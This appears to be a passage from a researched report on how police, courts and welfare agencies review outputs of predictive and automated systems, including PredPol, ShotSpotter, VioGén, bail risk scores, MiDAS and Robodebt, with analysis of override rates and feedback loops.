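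Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug crime records for 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. When Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm would have sent patrols, it predicted that a growing share of crime would be in those places.

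This was a simulation, and the 20% was an assumption. PredPol also objected that it does not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. But *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist offered the San Francisco police forecasts of drug crime.

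The loop should be weaker for burglary and car theft, which police mostly learn about from victims. It may not disappear, because more police can mean more recorded crime even when victims make the reports. Isaac describes a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10% increase in officers per resident went with a 1.5% increase in the reporting of household thefts.

### Forecasts that officers ignored

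The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield with crimes reported to the police between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime in type, place and time. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

The test made it fairly easy for a prediction to count as correct. According to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), reporters enlarged the boxes to 600 feet square and counted any matching crime during a shift of more than 11 hours. They also excluded predictions where an officer had visited the box, because the visit might have prevented a crime. Unreported crimes could not count as successes, however, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

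Most of the predictions were bound to be wrong, because the software made 80 a day while police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in almost ten months, or about one a day. Even if each crime had matched one prediction, more than 98% of the predictions would have failed. The share of crimes that the software anticipated is a fairer measure of its skill, but it was also low, at 34 of 336. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

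Low precision matters less in forecasts about places than in face searches, because a wrong forecast about a place does not accuse anyone. But the criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup that sending police to places without crime can still do harm, because "bad things could happen there".

Plainfield's officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. Captain David Guarino did not believe the department had used the software "that often, if at all", though a retired sergeant quoted on the company's website had boasted of training more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted locations. The records fit Guarino's account better, since none of the five arrests in those locations could have resulted from a prediction. None of the 37 other departments that The Markup asked could name an arrest that resulted from one.

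Nobody recorded why officers ignored the boxes, but lack of time seems an unlikely reason. Eighty predictions a day over four shifts is about 20 per shift. Recorded patrols averaged about 20 minutes, so one car could have covered a shift's boxes in under seven hours, plus driving time. The department's general lack of interest, which Guarino mentioned, seems a better explanation. In Elgin, Illinois, the police chief wrote that many officers believed their own experience already led them to similar predictions.

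Officers in Burbank, California, had less choice. According to Isaac, they had to spend 45 minutes in each of three assigned boxes. The software sometimes sent them to obvious places such as shopping centres, or to somewhere near a police station after a surge in reports there. Officers who could see that a forecast was poor could not override it. In a 2016 survey, 75% of rank-and-file officers described morale as low or extremely low, and the software was one of the main reasons, but the chief kept it.

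### Did following the forecasts lead to biased arrests?

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that PredPol's software was more likely to predict crime in areas with fewer white residents and in poorer communities. But at 11 departments that shared arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. If officers ignored the forecasts, as they did in Plainfield, the forecasts could not have affected whom they arrested.

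In Los Angeles, police tested PredPol's software in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol in their spare time. The map came from either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and officers were not told which.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between days when an algorithm drew the patrol map and days when it did not. Total arrests in the police divisions did not rise on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the boxes marked for patrol roughly doubled when the algorithm drew the map, but its boxes also contained more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the Foothill division and did not change significantly in the other two.

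Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result, although random assignment made it harder to get a favourable one by choosing convenient days. A more basic limitation is that the trial compared the software with an analyst. If the analyst's maps already sent too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods and the algorithm did the same, the trial would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the arrests themselves were biased.

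Isaac, who co-wrote the Oakland study, reanalysed the figures as arrests per resident. He reported that Black arrest rates inside the boxes tripled in Foothill and rose by 122% in the Southwest division on the algorithm's days, while changes for Latino and white residents were not statistically significant. He also found that more than a third of all arrests in each division were for offences such as loitering and drug possession, although the software forecast burglary and car crime.

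Isaac is right that failing to find a significant difference does not prove there is none. But his test seems to use rates per 100,000 residents where it should use numbers of arrests. That can make a change based on a handful of people look much more certain than it is, which matters in Foothill, where only 3.4% of residents were Black. Isaac also cautioned that his totals did not account for changes over time. The trial is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the software was no more biased than the analyst.

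It also leaves out most of what officers did in the boxes. Arrests made up only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public, and Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops or searches that ended without one. According to Isaac, a deputy chief said that officers felt "hyper-alert" in the boxes. A hyper-alert officer might treat someone waiting on a corner as suspicious, but the trial cannot show how often this happened or whether officers cited the forecast as a reason.

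### Chicago's list of people at risk

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was supposed to help police prevent shootings. In a 2013 pilot, the department gave commanders the names of the 426 people its software rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. Commanders were to arrange a preventive intervention, such as a visit to warn them and offer help.

*Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation by the research organisation RAND, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. Saunders and colleagues suggested that some officers had used the list as leads to close shooting cases. Another possible explanation is that the software had correctly picked out people who were more involved in violence than the comparison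 group.

A later undergraduate thesis, *Patrolling the Future* (2020), gives some support to the first explanation. It found that people eligible for the list were 2.07 times as likely as similar defendants to be found not guilty of all charges. People with previous drug arrests accounted for the difference. Police may have arrested them on weaker evidence, which courts then rejected, but the thesis does not show that officers consulted the list before each arrest.

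After the pilot, the program grew to cover 399,412 people by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Anyone arrested in the previous four years received a risk score, even if the arrest was for a minor offence and led to no conviction. A gunshot victim who had never been arrested did not, although the software was meant to predict victims as well as offenders.

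Officers had little basis for judging the scores. The department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, and two commanders told the inspector general's office they knew of no formal training. One commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but police records identified 16.3% as confirmed members. A reviewer who shares that commander's belief will probably treat a score as evidence of gang membership, even with plenty of time to consider it.

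The scores also reached people who had received no guidance on them. From March 2015, officers included the scores in arrest reports, and the department sometimes sent prosecutors records that contained them. Under the department's rules, people who had received a warning visit could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. An arrest that did not result in a conviction could therefore raise someone's score, lead to a visit and then make the next charge more serious.

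The inspector general did not measure how many names each commander handled or how long anyone spent on them. A commander could plausibly have looked into a few dozen people from the original list, but nobody could have investigated almost 400,000. Even so, the outdated scores and lack of training would have caused mistakes at any workload.

### What replaced these programs?

Chicago shut down its risk models on 1 November 2019, after spending $3.8 million in federal grants on them. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, the same year that Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing over concerns about civil liberties and racial discrimination. Adensamer and Klausner note that the German state of Baden-Württemberg gave up the PRECOBS program after disappointing or inconclusive results.

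Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, Resource Router. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code, but it still sells software for deciding where to send officers.

Some police want the software without the forecasts. The police in San Ramon, California, bought the cheapest of three levels of service that Geolitica offered them in 2022. Only the most expensive included automated patrol guidance. By 2026, newer products such as Longeye's were searching evidence from past crimes, so a detective at least has something to verify.

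Newark, New Jersey, used crime data in a way that relied less on patrols. Software that compared crimes with land use showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to choose lots for affordable homes, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. A wrong forecast used this way may put a park in the wrong place, but it doesn't lead to anyone being stopped or searched.

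### Reviewing a gunshot in under a minute

ShotSpotter's microphones pick up loud bangs across a neighbourhood. Software estimates where a sound came from by comparing when it reached different sensors, then classifies it as a gunshot or another noise. An employee at the company listens to the recording, looks at its waveform and either dismisses it or sends an alert to the police. The company aims to do this within 60 seconds.

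The review is fast because someone may be bleeding. But the reviewer can judge only the sound. Officers who arrive expecting an armed person have to determine whether anyone committed a crime, and who it was.

Chicago's inspector general examined the results in August 2021. Between January 2020 and May 2021, police received 50,176 alerts that the company had classed as probable gunshots, or about 97 a day. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. The share rises to 10.9% if the roughly 8,300 alerts with no recorded outcome are left out. Alerts without such evidence were not necessarily false, since a gunman may drive away and a revolver leaves no cartridge cases on the street.

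The low figure does show that police usually found no evidence to justify suspecting anyone nearby. Yet some officers cited the number of past alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there. This is a different kind of feedback loop, because alerts that reviewers had approved made people in the area seem more suspicious to these officers, even when the alerts had led to no evidence.

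The inspector general's figures cover only what happened after the company's review, so they do not show how many recordings each employee heard or dismissed, or whether reviewers made more mistakes on busy nights such as New Year's Eve, when there are both fireworks and celebratory gunfire. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024.

### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, software monitoring the cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's crisp packet as a gun. School security staff found no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called the local police. Officers arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched the 16-year-old, who had no weapon.

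The software's maker, Omnilert, said the system had worked as intended because it had passed a possible threat to people for verification. That is true of the software and the first reviewers. Public accounts do not include the number of alerts the security staff were handling, but their workload cannot explain the outcome for the student, because they made the right decision.

The mistake was letting people act on an alert without knowing the result of the review. The school could have withheld alerts from the principal until security staff had confirmed them, though this would delay the response to a real gun. Or it could have alerted everyone at once but required a call to security staff before anyone called the police. That call might take ten seconds, and in this case it would have prevented armed officers from being sent to a teenager who was eating crisps.

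## When software ranks cases by risk, how often do officials overrule it?

Officials overrule the software about 5% of the time in some systems and more than half the time in others. Spanish police leave a domestic violence score unchanged about 95% of the time, while the median judge in Kentucky rejected about two-thirds of the recommendations to release people without bail. Neither figure measures how carefully officials reviewed the cases.

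A *risk score* estimates how likely something is to happen, such as another assault or a missed court date. Agencies use these scores to give the most attention to the people who seem most dangerous or most in danger. An official who doubts a score can look for facts the software did not have.

### Spain's domestic violence scores

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén, a national system for monitoring violence against women by current or former partners, in 2007. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a police officer asks the victim a series of questions and enters her answers into software, which produces a score. Until 2025 there were five levels: "unappreciated" (negligible), low, medium, high and extreme. Each level comes with specific protection measures, and police reassess the risk periodically, according to the ministry's *Comprehensive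 follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*. Officers can raise a level they think is too low.

The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) cites the 95% figure from an audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms. Eticas had only limited data. Spanish officials later gave The New York Times the same figure, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Both figures may come from the same police records, so the second does not necessarily confirm the first.

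Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the victims had been rated at negligible or low risk. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again.

Whether 55 out of 98 is a bad result depends on how many women receive low scores. In Navarre, about 80% of open cases in February 2025 were at the two lowest levels, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). If the same were true nationally, a score unrelated to danger would have put about 80% of the women who were later killed at those levels. The share in the review was 56%, so the score seems to have identified some of the women in greater danger, although it gave low scores to more than half of those killed. The comparison is rough because Navarre is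 only one region and the protection that comes with a higher score may have prevented some killings.

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* argues that the software gives too little weight to psychological abuse and newer forms of non-physical violence, so an officer who hears about such abuse has a reason to raise the risk level. But only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed knew their score, and a woman who doesn't know her score can't tell the officer why it might be too low.

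Judges can overrule the score too, and the 95% figure doesn't include their decisions. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, one judge said she sometimes issues restraining orders for women rated at negligible or low risk, and sometimes sees no danger in cases with a higher score. The criminologist Juan Jose Medina said in the same report that nobody had systematically studied how VioGén influences police or courts.

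The 95% figure predates VioGén 2, a new version that came into use in 2025 with revised police rules. It drops the "unappreciated" level, which covered 40% of open cases in Navarre, so every case now counts as at least low risk. It also includes new risk indicators and draws on more police, prison and court databases, which may reveal a history of violence that the victim does not know about. Police must wait longer before reassessing the most dangerous cases, so that a woman's protection does not drop suddenly. Spain's Interior Ministry has also set up a committee to analyse the circumstances of each killing.

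### Kentucky's bail recommendations

American judges use risk scores to help decide whether someone who has been arrested should wait for trial at home or pay bail. In Kentucky, a court employee scored each defendant on 12 questions and told the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the points used from 2011 to 2013. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Scores of up to 5 were low, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high.

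In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up about 90% of cases. Just before the law, judges had released 32% of these defendants without money bail. The share of people released without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory, The Intercept (2020) reported. But Megan Stevenson, who first studied the law's effects, found that judges gradually returned towards their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

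The recommendation still influenced the judges. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which received the new recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions without money bail rose by 50% in the first group. Some of that rise may have come from judges who had not looked at the risk level until the law required it. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself increased such decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

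Most judges already knew the risk level, so they learned little about the defendant from the recommendation. Albright argues that it protected them from some of the blame for bad outcomes. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Once the legislature had recommended release, judges could share the blame with it. Decisions without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything about those defendants from a score, so the result supports Albright's explanation.

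In slides on the same research, Albright reports that judges departed from recommendations of lenient bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises an earlier version of the study, which also found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention. The racial difference in how often judges departed from lenient recommendations resembles the selective adherence seen in laboratory experiments, though defendants with the same score can still differ in ways that matter to a judge, such as the details of the charge.

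### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

A judge who follows a risk score's recommendation might have made the same decision without it, so comparing decisions with recommendations can't show how much the score influenced the judge. Two randomised trials measured that influence by showing judges the recommendation in some cases and withholding it in others. Both used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their age and criminal record, and a local formula that turns the scores into a recommendation.

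In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the software's risk assessment if the case number ended in an even digit (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Judges' decisions matched the software's recommendation 75% of the time when they had seen it and 70% when they had not, so most of the agreement would have happened without the software.

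Seeing the software's recommendation did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. When the two disagreed, the software's recommendation was usually harsher. Following it in every case would have led to more mistakes than the judges made about who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

The Utah trial covered 9,855 cases, and its judges had much less information. They decided from a written file, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The file contained the charges, a short sworn statement, usually by the arresting officer, and any criminal history the judge looked up. Figures in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) imply that judges went against 52% of the recommendations they saw. When they saw a recommendation to release, they set cash bail about 72% of the time.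 When judges did not see the recommendation, their decisions differed from it in 58% of cases, and they set cash bail in 80% of the cases where the software recommended release.

Utah's judges overruled the software about twice as often as Dane County's, but seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by about six percentage points in both places. The override rates differed mostly because judges' usual practice was already further from the software's recommendations in Utah. Judges there were harsher than the software, while Dane County's were more lenient.

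Judges within the same system also differ in how often they follow recommendations. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed fewer than 40% of recommendations to release, while 22% followed more than 70%. In Harris County, Texas, judges departed from the pretrial department's recommendations to release up to 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*.

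Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine*. They found frequent overrides, at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) showed in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that in Virginia, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but according to the review, the scores' influence there declined over time.

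That is reasonable evidence that American judges do not generally rubber-stamp the software's output. But the review was not systematic, and the best studies cover only a few tools, almost all in the United States. Its conclusion also may not apply to detectives with a face match, who must decide whether a particular person committed a past crime. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found people trusting software too much in tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing a fault, and too little when it predicts what people will do.

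### Staff who noticed wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare chance to see whether staff notice wrong scores in real cases. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss the case.

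For a time, the software miscalculated some of the records it used and showed workers the wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores. Of all cases labelled mandatory, workers sent 66% for investigation, but they sent only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were therefore more likely to overrule a label when it was mistaken, even though overruling one took extra work.

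Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They seem to have spotted real problems, because more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

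Workers could listen to the caller and look up the original records, which were often correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to judge cases before the software arrived, and newer staff might not do as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test these explanations separately.

The workers still investigated more than half of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, since a lower score does not mean a child is safe. Limited capacity probably also affected the results. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the software, apparently as many as it had staff for. Workers may have dismissed some high-scoring cases because the county could not investigate more, not because they doubted the score.

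### British tools for sorting police work

Some British police forces use software to help decide which crimes to investigate. Kent Police have used a tool that estimates whether an assault or public order offence can be solved. An officer who accepts the software's advice to close a case saves hours of work, and the victim may never learn that software influenced the decision.

Mistakes by such a tool are hard to detect, because police rarely solve a case that they have stopped investigating. If officers follow the advice every time, the tool will appear almost perfect. The override rate alone would not show how many solvable cases were closed, but a force could estimate this by investigating a random sample of the cases marked for closure. If officers solved 5 out of 50, and the force had already closed 1,000 similar cases, it could estimate that about 100 of those were solvable.

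Other tools sort work at an earlier stage. *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026) describes Untrite Thrive, which helps control-room staff decide where to send resources, and Qlik Sense, which Avon and Somerset Police use to monitor the likelihood of offending. A control-room worker may have only seconds to question a ranking while a caller is on the line. If the software ranks a call too low, the delay may cause harm before anyone reviews the ranking.

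Police have accepted wrong information from AI even when they had longer to check it. West Midlands Police used Microsoft's Copilot when deciding to keep fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match in November 2025. Copilot produced a false reference to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, which senior officers repeated in official meetings and to members of parliament. Copilot was generating text, not scoring cases, but its false claim was easy to check, unlike a prediction about someone's future behaviour.

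### Why do override rates differ so much?

The table compares the five systems whose override rates are known. For Kentucky it gives the rate for the median judge.

| System | Share overruled | What officials could consult | How they overruled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | About 5% | The victim's account and police records | Raised the level by hand |
| Bail in Dane County | About 25% | A court hearing and criminal records | Made a different bail decision |
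| "Mandatory" labels in Allegheny County | 34% | The phone call and county records | Got a supervisor's approval |
| Bail in Utah | About 52% | A written file | Chose another option online |
| Lenient bail in Kentucky | About two-thirds | A phone call lasting a few minutes | Said a few words |

Officials who are short of time do not seem to defer to the software automatically. Kentucky's judges decided within minutes and overruled it more often than any other officials in the table. They had set bail for years before the law changed, so a judge in a hurry could rely on old habits as easily as on the recommendation. A new police officer who has never handled domestic violence cases may have no such habits and depend more on the score. But none of these studies compared the same officials on busy and quiet days, so workload may still have affected how often they overruled the software.

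Having more information does not always lead to more overrides either. Utah's judges had only a thin file and still rejected most recommendations to release. Extra information may affect which scores officials change more than how many they change. In Allegheny County, it helped staff identify scores that were wrong.

Fear of blame can lead officials to follow the software or to overrule it. A bail judge who follows a recommendation to release someone risks a visible mistake, whereas a decision to set bail is rarely proved wrong. In Spain, the visible mistake is giving a woman too little protection, so fear of blame should encourage officers to raise her risk score, but they seldom do. They may feel that following the score is enough to protect them from blame if something goes wrong, or they may usually agree with it.

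Officials are probably also less likely to override the software when doing so takes more work. Saying a few words on the phone takes little effort, but having to ask a supervisor for approval may discourage some people. Before the software arrived in Allegheny County, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71%. The approval rule may explain part of that rise, although the score also gave workers new information. In Spain, raising a woman's risk level can mean more work for the police because it commits them to stronger protection. An overstretched unit could therefore have a reason to leave a score alone even if its officers had time to question it.

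### When is a low override rate a bad sign?

An accurate score should seldom need changing, so a low override rate does not prove that officials are approving scores without checking them. If police receive 1,000 scores and 50 are wrong, an officer who finds and corrects all 50 has an override rate of 5%. An officer who changes 50 scores at random has the same rate, but will correct only two or three of the wrong scores and introduce errors into about 47 that were right.

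A bad outcome also does not prove that an officer should have raised the risk level. A low score means that further violence is unlikely, not impossible, so some women with correct low scores will still be harmed. The 14% of low-risk women who reported more abuse may include many whose level an officer should have raised, but also women whose cases gave no warning that an officer could have noticed.

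The quality of overrides can vary widely even when their number does not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city. They compared each judge's results with what would have happened if the judge had released the same share of defendants but chosen those with the lowest risk scores. This separates good judgement from leniency, since a judge who jails more people will also see fewer defendants miss court or commit new crimes.

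Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate this from the results of more lenient judges. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the software when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

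The good and bad judges overruled the software at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the software lacked. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail. The bad judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, and they jailed more low-risk people after hearing the case of someone else who had committed a serious violent crime while on release. A court that encouraged more or fewer overrides to improve its decisions would have treated both groups alike.

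To find out whether Spanish police are checking VioGén's scores, researchers would need several kinds of data:

- The level the officer would have chosen before seeing the score.
- The time spent on the case, the officer's other open cases and the reason for any change.
- What happened to women whose scores officers changed and to similar women whose scores they left alone, including the protection each woman received.
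- Override rates for different groups of women and types of abuse.

The officer's own first judgement is probably the most useful of these, and the easiest to collect, since writing it down before seeing the score would take only a minute or two. A 95% acceptance rate would be no cause for concern in itself if officers had usually chosen the same level as the software beforehand. But if they often chose a higher level and then dropped it after seeing the score, they would be deferring to the software, and the women's later reports of violence would help show whether that was a mistake. Hiding the score in some cases, as the Wisconsin trial did, would be harder to justify when a woman's safety may depend on it.

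## What happens when review is cut to a signature or removed?

Mistakes that a basic check would catch can turn into debts, fines and criminal convictions, sometimes for years before anyone stops them. This happened to unemployed people in Michigan, welfare recipients in Australia, drivers in Baltimore and rail passengers in England. Officials in Michigan and Australia removed the reviewer from many cases. In Baltimore and England, someone still had to approve each case but often had very little time to look at it.

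Most of these systems used simple automation, not machine learning. They compared two records, measured a car's speed or moved forms through a court. They are still useful evidence because much of the harm came from what officials failed to check after a flag, and flags from more advanced software need checking too. A simple rule is easier to check than a trained model, so reviewers of newer systems may have a harder job.

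### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud and set penalties. It looked for discrepancies in claimants' records, such as wages that an employer had reported and the claimant had not. If a claimant did not answer the agency's questions, the agency treated the claimant as guilty.

The computer alone decided more than 20,000 cases, and staff had some involvement in about 28,000 others, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that when the state checked past cases, 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. That figure covers cases the computer decided, as the Associated Press (2017) noted, so it doesn't measure how often staff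 were wrong in the other 28,000. Some claimants wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

One cause was a fault in importing data. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the $47 million system often accused people without all the information it needed. A caseworker might have noticed an incomplete file and asked for the missing records.

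Checking the cases would not have taken many people. If each case took half an hour, 20,000 cases would have required 10,000 hours of work, or about three full-time caseworkers over the 22 months. Even at two hours a case, the agency would have needed about 13.

Appeals were a poor substitute for review. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. But in 2014 the agency did not properly notify the people it accused, so some could not appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars.

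The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and now leaves these decisions to trained staff. Two years later, it reported that it was refunding more than $20.8 million (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients had declared with their tax records. Tax records showed annual income, but benefits depended on fortnightly income, so the scheme often spread the annual figure evenly across the year.

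Averaging can create a debt where none exists. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly declares no income while on benefits. The tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

Officials had compared tax and welfare records before the scheme, and had done so with more care. According to Barnold Law (2023), a legal blog, the department had selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment, and a compliance officer had checked each one. By Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article on the findings of the royal commission that investigated it. Checking all of these the old way would have taken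 about 52 times as much staff time. A larger share of the flags was probably wrong, too, because the department was no longer selecting only the most likely overpayments.

A reviewer who asked for payslips would have found that the student's debt was false, but one who only confirmed the averaging would have approved it. The scheme needed a lawful method as well as more staff. The Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, and it ended in 2020. By then it had more than 500,000 victims, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

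In its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation to settle a class action.

### Baltimore's speed cameras

In Baltimore, cameras flagged speeding cars and a police officer had to approve each ticket. The city issued 700,000 speed camera tickets in the 2012 financial year, or about 1,900 a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would have filled four eight-hour shifts every day of the year.

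Officers might have missed some mistakes even with more time. An officer can check the number plate from a single photograph, but not the car's speed. To check the speed, the officer would need two photographs taken a known time apart, or another measurement that did not depend on the camera's radar.

Baltimore claimed that only 0.25% of its speed camera tickets were wrong. A consultant's audit of one day's tickets in 2012 found that more than 10% were wrong and another 26% were questionable, according to WORLD's *Speed trap flap snares Baltimore officials*. If that day was typical, the city issued about 70,000 wrong tickets in a year, at $40 each. The city received the audit in April 2013 but refused to give it to council members, according to Reason's *Baltimore Secret Audit Found Speed Camera Error Rate 40 Times Higher*. The public learned the results only when The Baltimore Sun obtained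 a copy.

Baltimore shut the cameras down, and in December 2014 the mayor promised to adopt the city inspector general's recommendations for any future program (Baltimore Mayor's Office, *Mayor Rawlings-Blake's Statement on Inspector General's Speed Camera Report*, 2014). The city later brought the cameras back. The Baltimore City Department of Audits examined the new program's records from July 2017 to April 2018, partly to check whether anyone had properly reviewed violations before the tickets went out.

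A signature shows that an officer approved a ticket, but not whether the officer looked at it. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *Traffic Camera Safety Program Follow-up* (2026) discusses the inspector general's earlier advice that the city's police add quality controls for approved tickets and obtain data on how officers reviewed them. The police had by then become faster at issuing tickets, and almost all went out before the legal deadline. But faster approval is an improvement only if officers still look at the evidence.

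### England's Single Justice Procedure

The Single Justice Procedure, introduced in England and Wales in 2015, lets one magistrate decide a minor case on paper, without a hearing. Magistrates are volunteers who usually have no legal training, so a legal adviser supports them. The procedure covers only offences that cannot lead to prison, and almost all defendants receive a fine.

*Industrial-scale prosecution* (Gibbs, 2025), a study for the charity Transform Justice, counts 780,383 of these prosecutions in 2024, more than half of all criminal prosecutions. Speeding is the most common offence, and the vehicle licensing agency brings almost a quarter of the cases, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Statistics in development* (2025). So many cases probably begin with a camera or a database search. Others begin with a ticket inspector and involve no automated flag.

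Gibbs found that in many cases nobody reviews the decision to charge, although the prosecuting organisation is supposed to decide whether a charge is justified before the magistrate considers the evidence. When the rail regulator asked train companies how they decided whom to prosecute, it found no evidence of a formal test at four of them.

The magistrate may then have up to 100 cases to get through in a day. In a pilot, courts gave magistrates a "recommended 90-second baseline" for each case, according to a confidential report obtained by the Evening Standard. Magistrates in London took two and a half minutes on average, but at one session, one of them convicted and sentenced 204 drivers in 55 minutes, or one every 16 seconds.

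Some cases are quick because the defendant has not replied and there is little to read. Heidi Alexander, then a justice minister, told Parliament that magistrates could take as long as they needed and had no target for the number of cases in a session (Alexander 2024, *Prosecutions*). But a significant proportion of magistrates feel they do not always have enough time, according to the Magistrates' Association's *Single Justice Procedure needs reform, say magistrates*. A long list of cases can put pressure on magistrates even without a target.

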